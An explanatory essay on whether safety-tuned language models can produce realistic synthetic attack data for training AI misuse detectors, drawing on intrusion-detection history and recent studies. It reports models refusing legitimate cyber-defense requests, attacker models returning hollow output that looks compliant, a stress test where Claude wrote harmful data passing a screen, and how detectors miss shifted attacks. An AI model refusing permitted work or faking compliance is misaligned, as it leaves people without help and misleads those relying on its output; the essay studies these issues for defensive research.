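# Whether safety-tuned models can supply realistic attack data for training AI defenses

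## How attack detectors are trained, and why examples of real attacks are scarce

Companies that offer large language models to the public expect some people to misuse them. A user may ask for help with fraud or malware, or try a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Most developers therefore run a detector alongside the model. The detector is a classifier, usually a smaller model, that labels a prompt or response as harmful or harmless. Detectors learn from examples, but examples of real attacks are hard to get, so developers have language models write many of the training examples. These are usually called synthetic attack data.

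Many of the models that write these examples were trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer is asking a model that avoids harmful text to write it convincingly, then training a detector on the output. It is unclear whether that output resembles what attackers send, or whether a detector needs it to.

### What a detector does

A detector scores how harmful a text looks, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold set by the operator. The text may be the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. Some detectors instead read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes running several classifiers at once during conversations with Claude, each detecting one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the system can add cautionary instructions to the model's prompt or, in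 a few cases, stop the response. Users with repeated violations can lose their accounts.

To train a detector, the developer collects examples, has people or models label them, and adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. The detector's performance depends heavily on these examples. When the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 was blocking too many ordinary health questions, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules defining what was in scope, took comments from experts, made new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology-related blocks fell by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

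A monitor watches a model's use or behavior over time and flags what looks harmful. This helps because some misuse can't be recognized from a single exchange. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website, which could be a software test or one of thousands of clicks in a scheme to defraud advertisers. Their monitor summarizes each interaction, then summarizes the summaries (typically for one user at a time) and passes suspicious patterns to human reviewers, with pointers to the interactions behind them. A monitor can also be more accurate than a detector that has to answer while the user waits, because it can be bigger and slower, as Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out.

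### Why real attacks are hard to get

Attacks are rare. The best published numbers are old and come from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. At the second rate, someone would have to read nearly 6,000 random prompts, on average, to find one example. Only 3.4% of random samples received any undesired label.

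The team worked around this with active learning, using the current detector to choose what people label next. This raised the share of undesired samples to about 40%. However, apart from a random stream, the method picks only texts that the detector already scores as harmful or uncertain. If the detector confidently scores an attack as harmless, labelers will see it only if it is in the random stream.

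More recent figures are just as small, though they concern distress rather than attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01% of messages and signs of suicidal thinking at 0.05%. Because large providers handle so many messages, even tiny shares can amount to many cases. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026), although that total also covers breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The large providers therefore probably see plenty of real misuse, but nearly everyone else lacks access to examples of it.

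Privacy is the main reason examples of real attacks are scarce. Markov and colleagues could not share their test set of real traffic "for privacy and legal reasons" and published results on public data instead. Since then, access has narrowed even inside the companies. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a safety system for these customers that shows OpenAI's staff only the type and severity of an alert, not the flagged content. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring such customers to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lets only a few approved reviewers read flagged conversations. The newer plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier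 Safeguards with our customers* keeps the data in the customer's own cloud and sends the flags to the customer's staff. These rules cover business traffic, and Anthropic still retains consumer chats. But outsiders mostly see real misuse through narrative accounts, such as the case studies in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). These case studies help readers understand attackers but are a poor substitute for thousands of labeled prompts.

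Labeling also costs money and wears people down. Markov and colleagues found that vague instructions made annotators fall back on their own judgment and label inconsistently, so the team held regular calibration sessions and audits. For the dataset in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), a data company supplied a core team of 20 to 30 long-term annotators, who had to pass an exam before they started and whose work auditors sampled every day. Experts disagree too. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech labeling, cites the documented psychological risks of long exposure to hostile text as a reason to have people do less labeling.

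A detector that screens responses needs harmful responses to train on, and these become "statistically sparse" as models get safer, according to *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026). When a model refuses an attack, developers can still collect the prompt, but there is no harmful response to collect.

### Models as stand-in attackers

Developers began using language models early on to write missing training examples. OpenAI's moderation team could not find public datasets for some categories, such as self-harm, so it had GPT-3 write the first examples from templates. A model that writes synthetic examples is called a generator, and three kinds are relevant here.

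A safety-tuned generator is a model whose developer trained it to refuse or soften harmful requests. Nearly all commercial chatbots are safety-tuned, and a provider may add a separate filter. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish-language safety classifier, reports that such a filter let through only 14 of 200 requests to a GPT-5 chat model for synthetic attack prompts. The developers instead used a program that combined stock verbs, targets, actions and contexts into grammatical Polish commands. The other requests were blocked by the provider's filter, not refused by the model, but the case shows how a safeguard can shape a training set.

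A helpful-only generator is a model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse. Companies mostly keep such models in-house. Anthropic has used the detail in one such model's answers as a baseline for judging how much detail red teamers (people authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses) extracted from a guarded model.

An uncensored generator is a released model whose refusals someone has removed or weakened after training. Academic researchers can obtain these models. For example, *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used one to write the harmful text for its experiments because real examples across enough categories were scarce.

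### What a test on synthetic attacks can hide

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. The base rate, meaning the share of all prompts that are attacks, is 0.1%. The developer has tested the attack detector on synthetic attacks and harmless prompts. It missed 1% of the attacks (its false negative rate) and flagged 1% of the harmless prompts (its false positive rate).

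From these figures, the developer expects the detector to catch 990 attacks, miss 10, and raise 9,990 false alarms. Only about one flag in eleven is a real attack, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of both attacks and non-attacks, because the base rate of attacks is so low. Medical tests for rare diseases have the same problem.

If real attacks look different from the synthetic ones and the detector catches only 80% of them, misses rise from 10 to 200. This difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. Tests on synthetic attacks won't reveal the problem, since the detector still catches 99% of those. The problem is also hard to notice in live traffic, because total flags drop only from 10,980 to 10,790, less than 2%. To find the missed attacks, someone would have to read the unflagged prompts, about 5,000 for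 each miss. Sumers and colleagues call human review of unflagged traffic impractical at the scale of modern systems and say it also raises privacy concerns.

Even when the developer has real attacks to test on, a popular summary statistic called AUROC can hide the problem. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the detector's threshold. In the invented example, if the 200 missed attacks all score just under the threshold, they still score higher than the 99% of harmless prompts that the detector lets through. The AUROC on real attacks could then be as high as 0.998, even though the detector misses a fifth of them.

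In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four open chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. On Llama 2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family but caught only 11.4% of those attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The missed attacks scored just below the threshold. When it was loosened enough to raise false alarms from 5.4% to 7.6%, the detector caught all of them.

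Harmless prompts can shift as well. Developers usually set a threshold by scoring a batch of harmless prompts and choosing the score that only the permitted share exceeds, which is the 95th percentile for a 5% limit on false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues did this for the same detector with 200 curated instructions, then ran it on prompts from real users. Depending on the chat model, it flagged 11.6–27.2% of them, 2.3 to 5.4 times the limit. Some deviation is normal with only 200 prompts, but the researchers estimate that chance would rarely push the rate past about 9%. If the hypothetical detector's false-alarm rate rose by the same factors, its 9,990 false alarms would become roughly 23,000 to 54,000.

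A 1% limit on false positives is not especially strict. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05% of production traffic, including correct refusals. A stricter limit requires a higher detection threshold, so more attacks can go undetected. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the limit to 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families.

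Developers can deliberately test detectors under distribution shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of detectors for cyber misuse of Google's Gemini models, used only test sets chosen to differ from the training data, and drew some of its harmless examples from user traffic with personal details removed. Providers can easily collect real harmless prompts, but real attacks are scarce.

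### Three claims to keep apart

The worry about synthetic attack data is really three claims:

- (a) Synthetic attacks differ from real ones.
- (b) Safety training, and not machine writing in general, causes the difference.
- (c) The difference makes detectors worse in use.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. A detector trained on synthetic attacks might work well even if they are longer or more polite than real ones, because it has learned features that both share. If every language model writes unconvincing attacks, refusals aren't the cause, and switching to an uncensored generator won't help. To test the role of safety training, researchers need generators that differ in refusal training and in as little else as possible. They also need attacks from real people to measure the effect on detectors.

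For OpenAI's moderation project, Markov and colleagues trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labeled examples of real traffic. They tested all three on real traffic and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about the base rate. For self-harm, adding synthetic data raised the score only from 0.063 to 0.086, while adding real traffic raised it to 0.621.

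The effect of adding synthetic examples varied by category. The score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, while the score for extremely graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Many of the synthetic examples were template sentences meant to correct a bias in the hate category, so they were not a fair test of machine-written self-harm text. GPT-3 also came out in 2020, before refusal training was standard, so a habit of refusing is unlikely to explain any flaws in its examples.

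## What computer security learned from unrepresentative attack data

Computer security researchers faced the same shortage long before chatbots existed. They needed recordings of attacks to build intrusion detectors, programs that watch network traffic or computer logs for signs of a break-in. Real recordings were full of sensitive information, so researchers simulated attacks or combined data from several sources. Detectors often scored well on this data for reasons that had little to do with attacks.

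### The simulated air force base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the most comprehensive comparison of intrusion detectors up to that time, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team first considered attacking a working network and recording what happened, but this would have exposed private data and could have damaged the network, according to Lippmann, Fried and colleagues in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*. It also considered removing private details from real recordings and inserting attacks. That would have meant checking every email and file transfer, and the inserted attacks might have introduced artifacts, which are traces of how the data was produced. The team instead built a private network and generated both the attacks and the ordinary traffic on it.

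The network imitated a small Air Force base connected to the internet. Programs simulated secretaries, programmers and managers by sending mail, browsing saved copies of websites and logging in to other machines. The team generated some of the emails from the word-pair frequencies of about 10,000 real ones. For the attacks, it mostly adapted existing attack programs, and getting each one to work took between a week and a month. The 1998 data contained more than 300 attacks in nine weeks of traffic, seven for training and two for testing.

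The designers knew that a detector might rely on incidental features of the attacks. Some attacks used X Windows, which displays one computer's programs on another's screen, so the team had simulated ordinary users produce X Windows traffic as well. Otherwise, a detector could have caught those attacks just by flagging all X Windows traffic.

Six research groups took part in 1998. At 10 false alarms a day, the best systems caught 63–93% of attacks of the kinds in the training data. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two important categories, break-ins from outside and attempts to knock a service offline.

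John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University then published a critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000). McHugh's main criticism was that nobody had shown that detectors would raise false alarms at the same rate on the simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real internet traffic contains odd or malformed data from buggy software, which network engineers call "crud". It can look like an attack, and as far as McHugh could tell, the simulated traffic contained none of it.

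The traffic volume was also suspiciously low. McHugh estimated a few tens of kilobits per second for a base with hundreds of workstations, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second. The mix of attacks was odd too, with between 34 and 114 in each of the four categories, although scans for weaknesses were by far the most common kind in practice. Most attacks hit a handful of machines, so participants could have cut their false alarms by ignoring the rest of the base, though McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing this. Whether these problems changed the results is unclear ("Perhaps and perhaps not," McHugh wrote), but the evaluators had the burden of showing that they hadn't, and the public record contained no pilot study.

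### A detector that read one byte

Three years later, *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) showed that it did matter, at least for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. One of Mahoney and Chan's own detectors had been catching many attacks through the time to live (TTL) field, a counter that makes lost packets expire. The hostile packets had a TTL one lower than the background traffic. They believed this happened because the Lincoln team had generated the attacks and the background traffic on different physical machines. A real attacker's packets would not have this TTL difference.

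To test how much artifacts like this could help a detector, they wrote one that "could not possibly work". It read a single byte from the first packet of each incoming connection and raised an alarm if that value had never appeared in training. Of the bytes they tried, the third byte of the sender's address worked best, catching 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. In the official 1999 evaluation, the top four systems had caught 40–55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

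Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a university server. The address version now caught none of the 177 attacks. The version that read the TTL had caught 24 attacks with 4 false alarms, but now caught 5 attacks with 43 false alarms.

The simulated background traffic was far too uniform. Its incoming connections came from only 29 different addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. Its web requests named 5 different browsers or other programs, compared with 807 in the real requests. Real requests also contained misspelled keywords, such as "Connnection" with three n's. The real sample was several times larger, but that doesn't explain the difference, because half of the 29 addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the simulated traffic, while new addresses kept appearing in the real traffic until the end.

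The simulation's background traffic was so clean that almost anything unfamiliar was an attack. The only simulated mail connections that skipped the customary greeting came from two kinds of attack. A rule against skipping it would have caught both, but about 3% of real mail connections also skip the greeting.

The researchers also tested five more serious detectors on the mixed traffic and judged whether each detection relied on something plausibly related to the attack. One of them, NETAD, had caught 128 attacks in the simulation, 61 of them for plausible reasons. With real traffic mixed in, it caught 41, 27 of them for plausible reasons. It lost most of its implausible detections, but also more than half of its plausible ones, because real traffic set off more false alarms, which used up its allowance. The researchers called their criteria "somewhat subjective", and all of the real traffic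 came from one server, but these limitations don't easily explain the collapse of the one-byte detector.

Researchers kept using the DARPA data even after its artifacts were well known. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) described it as still widely used. Researchers had little else to use, since public collections of real traffic left out packet contents.

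### Why good detectors stayed in the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators seldom used machine learning to detect intrusions, even though papers kept reporting excellent results and the technique was succeeding in product recommendation and spam filtering. They argued that machine learning is good at recognizing things that resemble its training examples but bad at anomaly detection, which means finding things that don't. That requires a nearly complete picture of normal traffic, and normal traffic varies enormously.

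Mistakes also do more harm in this field than in book recommendation, where they hardly matter. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be a disaster. The Lincoln team had similarly said that the workload from hundreds of false alarms a day makes a system almost unusable. Even a correct alarm may not help much, because the detector only flags unusual activity and the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson added that the shortage of good data made it hard to evaluate detectors properly.

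The evaluation problem persists. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, compared studies that ranked algorithms for intrusion detection. The top algorithm was random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) in one study, with 99.9% accuracy, a simple type of neural network in another, and a different type of neural network in a third. Le argues that the studies were designed differently, and that this can change the scores by more than the gaps between the algorithms.

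### How common the mistakes are

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper contained at least three of the mistakes. Five of the ten mistakes are relevant to synthetic attacks.

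| Mistake | What it means | Share of the 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data doesn't represent what the detector will meet | 90%, at least partly |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that wouldn't be available in practice | 73%, at least partly |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the detector in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits | More than 50%, at least partly |
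| Spurious correlations | The detector relies on artifacts that happen to separate the classes | 20%, fully |
| Base-rate neglect | The authors overlook how rare attacks are when they interpret the results | 10%, fully |

The last two figures leave out papers where the mistake was only partly present, so they aren't comparable with the others. The figure for spurious correlations is probably too low, because reviewers counted a mistake only when they could see it in the paper, and many papers include no analysis of what their detector relied on. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples rather than at random, so the percentages are a rough guide.

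Sampling bias causes much of the distribution shift that a detector later encounters. If the developer collects data in a way that favors some kinds of examples, the detector then has to handle kinds that were underrepresented in its training data. Arp and colleagues list synthetic data as a common source of this bias in security, but also as a possible remedy, since well-chosen synthetic examples can fill gaps in a dataset.

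Data snooping can be subtle. If one of two near-identical virus variants is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the detector has more or less been trained on the test example. Synthetic attacks can create a similar problem when one generator writes both the training and test sets. The test can be too easy even if no text appears in both sets, because they share the generator's patterns.

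The clearest of the paper's own experiments concerns Android malware. Researchers often take apps from AndroZoo, a huge public collection from many app stores. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten virus scanners flag as malicious come from Chinese stores. A researcher who samples apps without checking their source will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese stores.

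Arp and colleagues built one dataset like this, with 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from two Chinese stores. They built a second with the same harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play. They trained and tested two known types of malware detector on each. DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malware in the mixed-store dataset and 84.6% in the Google-only one. The other detector's rate fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless.

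The web address play.google.com was one of the five features DREBIN relied on most to recognize harmless apps, so DREBIN had partly learned to tell which store an app came from. The experiment shows how much of a good score can come from the origin of the data. It doesn't show how the detector trained on mixed stores would do on malicious apps from Google Play, since each detector was tested on the kind of data it had trained on.

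A second experiment used traffic from a small network of PCs and smart devices on which researchers had staged an infection by Mirai, a program that takes over such devices. A detector made of 13 small neural networks caught 88.2% of the malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Arp and colleagues compared it with a textbook rule for spotting outliers, based only on the number of packets arriving every ten seconds, which caught 99.6%. Counting packets was enough because the simulated attack sent so many of them, whereas a real infection would probably be a tiny part of the traffic.

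### Malware tests with the wrong dates and proportions

Detectors can also learn to tell when an example was made. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested DREBIN and another published detector, MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% of the apps were malicious, which is close to most estimates of the real share.

Researchers had usually split their apps at random between training and testing. A detector could therefore train on malware from 2016 and be tested on malware from 2014, and it had usually seen a relative of every test example. Pendlebury and colleagues instead trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years. They scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of malware caught. The F1 score of one detector, DREBIN, fell from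 0.91 to 0.58.

Another problem with MaMaDroid was that its best published score came from a dataset that was 86% malware. The scores below are from Pendlebury and colleagues, who used the same share of malware for training and testing in each case.

| MaMaDroid's F1 score | 90% malware | 10% malware |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

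MaMaDroid is weaker on newer apps, which is obvious when 10% of the test apps are malware but hard to see when 90% are. At 90%, a detector that flags every app would score 0.95, so even a poor detector can score well. At 10%, flagging every app scores only 0.18.

Pendlebury and colleagues also tried taking the harmless and malicious apps from different periods, as some researchers had done by combining collections. At 10% malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.65, about twice its realistic score. Their explanation is that a detector can learn to date an app from the Android functions it uses. If all the malware in the data is older than some function, any app in the data that uses that function must be harmless. The app-store problem was similar, except that the harmless and malicious apps came from different stores and the detector could learn to tell the stores apart.

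Retraining detectors on newer malware helps, but the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that they may still be inconsistent over time. Jailbreaks also change, often faster than a developer can collect them.

### How much of this applies to language models

None of these experiments involved prompts or chatbots, so their results don't show how large the effect is for a detector of AI misuse, but they do show where to look for it. The app-store experiment is the closest match. Because real attacks are so scarce, the easiest training set to build combines harmless prompts from users with attacks from a generator. The labels then also separate human writing from machine writing, so a detector could score well by recognizing machine writing. Researchers have since looked for shortcuts of this kind in prompt detectors.

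Mahoney and Chan blamed the Lincoln data's weakness on its artificial background traffic. They thought the team had simulated most of the attacks correctly, since nearly all of them ran published attack code. With prompts, the attacks are artificial and the background can be real, so the same repair may not work. Mahoney and Chan's detectors learned only from the background, so adding real traffic to it helped them model normal traffic. A detector that learns from labeled examples of both attacks and harmless prompts might get worse if the developer replaced machine-written harmless prompts with real ones but kept the machine-written attacks, because authorship would become an even better clue to the label. The equivalent repair for this kind of detector is to add real attacks, or harmless prompts written by the same generator that wrote the attacks.

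Some of the security researchers' checks need almost no adapting. For example, a developer could train a crude classifier that uses only a prompt's length or punctuation. If it separates attacks from harmless prompts nearly as well as the real detector does, the dataset has the same problem as the Mirai recording. This check takes little effort and is worth doing, though it finds only the artifacts that someone thinks to test for.

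Base rates matter even more for chatbots than for Android apps. Only one in eleven flags from the hypothetical chatbot detector described earlier was correct. If 10% of the prompts had been attacks, the same share as in the malware study, eleven in twelve of its flags would have been correct.

Sommer and Paxson's argument is more encouraging for chatbot developers, because most detectors of AI misuse learn from labeled attacks and look for similar ones, which machine learning does well. But if the training attacks don't resemble real ones, the detector has to find attacks unlike any it was trained on, which machine learning does less well.

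The analogy is weakest for the artifacts themselves. The TTL artifact was a fixed result of how the Lincoln team had set up its machines, and once Mahoney and Chan had found which field it was in, they could set their detector to ignore that field. A language model's artifacts can instead appear in word choice, length, politeness or the order of details in a request, and they can change with the model, the instructions and the sampling settings. A developer who removes one artifact can't be sure what others remain, and a new generator may introduce different ones.

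The Lincoln team had one simulated base, but a developer can use many generators and thousands of different instructions, which could also help by keeping any single pattern from appearing in every attack. Some patterns may even be useful for detection. Real attackers presumably have language models write some of their prompts, in which case machine-sounding text is weak evidence of an attack outside the training data too. Arp and colleagues note more generally that a correlation that is spurious in one setting can be a valid signal in another.

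Another difference is that the Lincoln team checked that each attack worked against a real machine before including it. A generator can produce a request for help with fraud that no fraudster would send, and no such test would expose it. Developers can test a jailbreak by trying it on the target model, but they can judge whether an ordinary harmful request is realistic only by comparing it with what real people ask.

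Using many generators also helps only with biases that differ between them. If safety training makes all of them soften their attacks in similar ways, adding more safety-tuned models will give the detector more attacks softened in those ways.

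## How safety training changes the attacks a model will write

Safety training can make a model refuse to write some of the attacks a developer asks for. It can also soften the attacks, making them milder or clumsier than what a real attacker would send, or narrow their range, so that 1,000 attacks contain far fewer than 1,000 different ideas. Refusals are easy to count, but softened or repetitive attacks look like successes in the developer's logs.

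### Asking for harm and supplying it

How often a model refuses depends on whether it is asked to write harmful requests, which are used to train detectors that screen prompts, or harmful answers, which are used to train detectors that screen responses. A request for a phishing email can be a dozen words long and contain nothing a fraudster could use, while the answer is the phishing email itself. Developers train models mainly to withhold the answer, so a model may write the request and then refuse to fulfill it.

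Some researchers rely on safety-tuned models to write attack data. For *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini wrote requests that a safety-tuned model should refuse, 100 per category. One category covered violence, illegal activity and dangerous content. The researchers told both models to leave out disclaimers and moral framing, presumably because models tend to add them.

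Jailbreaks are a harder case, because a working jailbreak is itself useful to an attacker. Most of the instruction-tuned models that *ATTCK-R* (2026) tried in the attacker role refused, in some cases by returning correctly formatted output with no real attack in it.

This hollow compliance is worse for a training set than an open refusal, which a program can detect and discard. A program that checks only the format will label the hollow attack as a real one, and a detector trained on it will learn to flag harmless text.

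### Refusal as selection

Refusals also change the mix of attacks. If a developer requests each kind of attack in proportion to its share of real misuse, p, and the generator complies with a fraction c of the requests for that kind, then that kind's share of the finished dataset is p × c divided by the generator's overall compliance rate. The overall compliance rate is the sum of p × c across all kinds of attack.

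The table shows an invented example with 1,000 requests.

| Kind of attack | Share of real misuse | Compliance rate | Attacks written | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50% | 90% | 450 | about 74% |
| Scams | 30% | 50% | 150 | about 25% |
| Malware | 20% | 5% | 10 | about 2% |

The generator writes 610 attacks. Malware makes up a fifth of real misuse but only about one in sixty of these examples. If the model had complied with 61% of the requests for every kind of attack, the developer would have had the same number of attacks in the right mix. The skew in a dataset therefore depends on how much compliance differs between kinds of attack, and the overall refusal rate is a poor guide to it.

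Retrying refused requests helps only partly. If the developer requests each attack up to four times, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, compliance on malware rises from 5% to about 19%. Malware then makes up 4.5% of the dataset, still far short of 20%. Real retries may help less, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again.

The developer could instead set a quota and keep asking until there are enough malware examples. At 5% compliance, 200 examples take about 4,000 requests. The quota corrects the proportions, but refusals still skew the examples within each category. The few malware requests that the model fulfills are probably the mildest or vaguest ones, and a count of examples by category won't show this.

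Real models do refuse unevenly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defense competition, in which every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, ranging from 6.6% to 19.5% by model. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests that meant the same thing without such words. The requests were for help with defense, not for attack data, but if a generator refused at the same rates, an even mix of the two wordings would produce a dataset with about 44% of its examples from requests with security vocabulary and 56% from requests without it, a mild skew.

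Differences between topics can be much larger. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, refused 98.3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. In *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026), the same model refused only 9.47% of harmful political prompts, such as requests for propaganda. If a developer sent the model equal numbers of both kinds of request and kept the answers it didn't refuse to give, about 98% of them would be political. The exact ratio means little, because the two studies used different judges and settings, and both measured whether the model answers harmful requests, not whether it writes them. Still, the difference in judges alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 90 percentage points.

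### The coverage gap

López-Ávila and colleagues also measured how much data a pipeline loses when it silently drops failed generations. Their failures were the opposite of those in attack generation, because they wanted refusals and the model sometimes answered instead. They wanted to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They gave it about 40,000 harmful political prompts with an instruction to refuse, and used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to check that each response was a refusal.

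After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) had no accepted refusal, which the researchers call a coverage gap. Repeated attempts and a stronger instruction reduced the gap to 79 prompts (0.20%). The researchers could measure it only in a later version of the dataset, because they hadn't saved a list of what they dropped from the first. Many developers of attack data probably can't measure their own gaps for the same reason.

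The researchers suggest that the dropped prompts "may be the hardest examples", which is plausible but untested. They trained models on four versions of the data but declined to rank the versions, so the experiment shows how large the gap is but not whether it does harm. In attack data, the missing examples would be those the generator refuses most firmly, which are likely to be the most harmful and the ones a detector most needs to catch.

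One of the researchers' repairs can't be used for attacks. They filled in missing refusals with neutral ones from other prompts, since a sentence like "I can't help with that" fits almost any harmful request. They point out that this doesn't work for answers, because each answer is specific to its prompt. Attacks are just as specific, so a developer who is missing examples of malware can't substitute a generic attack.

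### Attacks that safety-tuned models do write

But safety-tuned models don't always refuse. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) needed 300 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for *The Safety Operator*, a study of how safety instructions affect a model. The public benchmark JailbreakBench has only 100, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write the other 200. Each harmful prompt is a direct request of 12 to 14 words on a subject such as fraud, hacking or weapons. Its harmless partner covers the same subject and uses some of the same key words.

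The researchers set a quota for each category, so uneven refusals could not distort the balance between categories. One model wrote both halves of every new pair, so machine writing does not reveal the label.

Dherin and colleagues don't establish whether Claude's attacks are any good. They give no refusal rate and don't say how many pairs they threw away. They also spread the original and generated prompts almost evenly across their training, validation and test sets. This made the sets comparable, but it means a score for a whole set can't show whether Claude's prompts were easier to refuse than the originals.

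A short request is also about the easiest kind of attack data to get from a safety-tuned model. Such a model can write longer and more harmful material too. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic stress test in which Claude, when instructed to, wrote harmful training data that passed an automated screen.

Direct measurements of how often current models refuse to write test attacks are hard to find. The nearest figures cover related tasks and vary widely. *ATTCK-R* reports that most candidate attackers refused, and the provider's filter described earlier blocked most requests for Polish attack prompts. But *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no lasting refusals in 400 penetration tests (attempts to break into a system with its owner's permission). Those tests used four mostly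 older models, which were carrying out attacks rather than writing examples for a dataset.

An earlier draft of the penetration-testing study put Claude's refusal rate at 42%. The researchers withdrew that figure after discovering they had counted capacity failures in Anthropic's service as refusals. A developer who logs every failed request as a refusal could also mistake server overload for an effect of safety training.

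These results suggest that a developer's success in getting attack data depends heavily on the model, the provider's filters and the kind of text. Safety training makes some attack data hard or impossible to get, but many developers can still get what they ask for. For them, the quality of the attacks matters more than the refusal rate.

### Villains who shout

The most detailed evidence of softening comes from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models play fictional villains. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted characters from a large collection of literary scenes into four moral levels: moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables*; characters who are flawed but good; egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily being malicious; and villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*. The resulting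 benchmark, Moral RolePlay, tests models on 800 characters, 200 from each level.

Each model received a character profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform the part as an expert actor, and then continued the story. A language model acting as judge listed every inconsistency between the performance and the character's traits, and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

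where D is the total severity of all the inconsistencies, M is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term is a small bonus for longer performances, which have more room for mistakes. A character who speaks four times, with one inconsistency of severity 2 and one of severity 3, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8.

| Moral level | Average score |
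|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Scores fell at every step. The total drop of 0.59 roughly equals the deduction for one more minor inconsistency per character, so the models were worse at playing villains but not incapable of it. The pattern held when the prompt's point of view changed. Letting models reason before answering didn't help, and the average villain score fell slightly, from 2.59 to 2.57.

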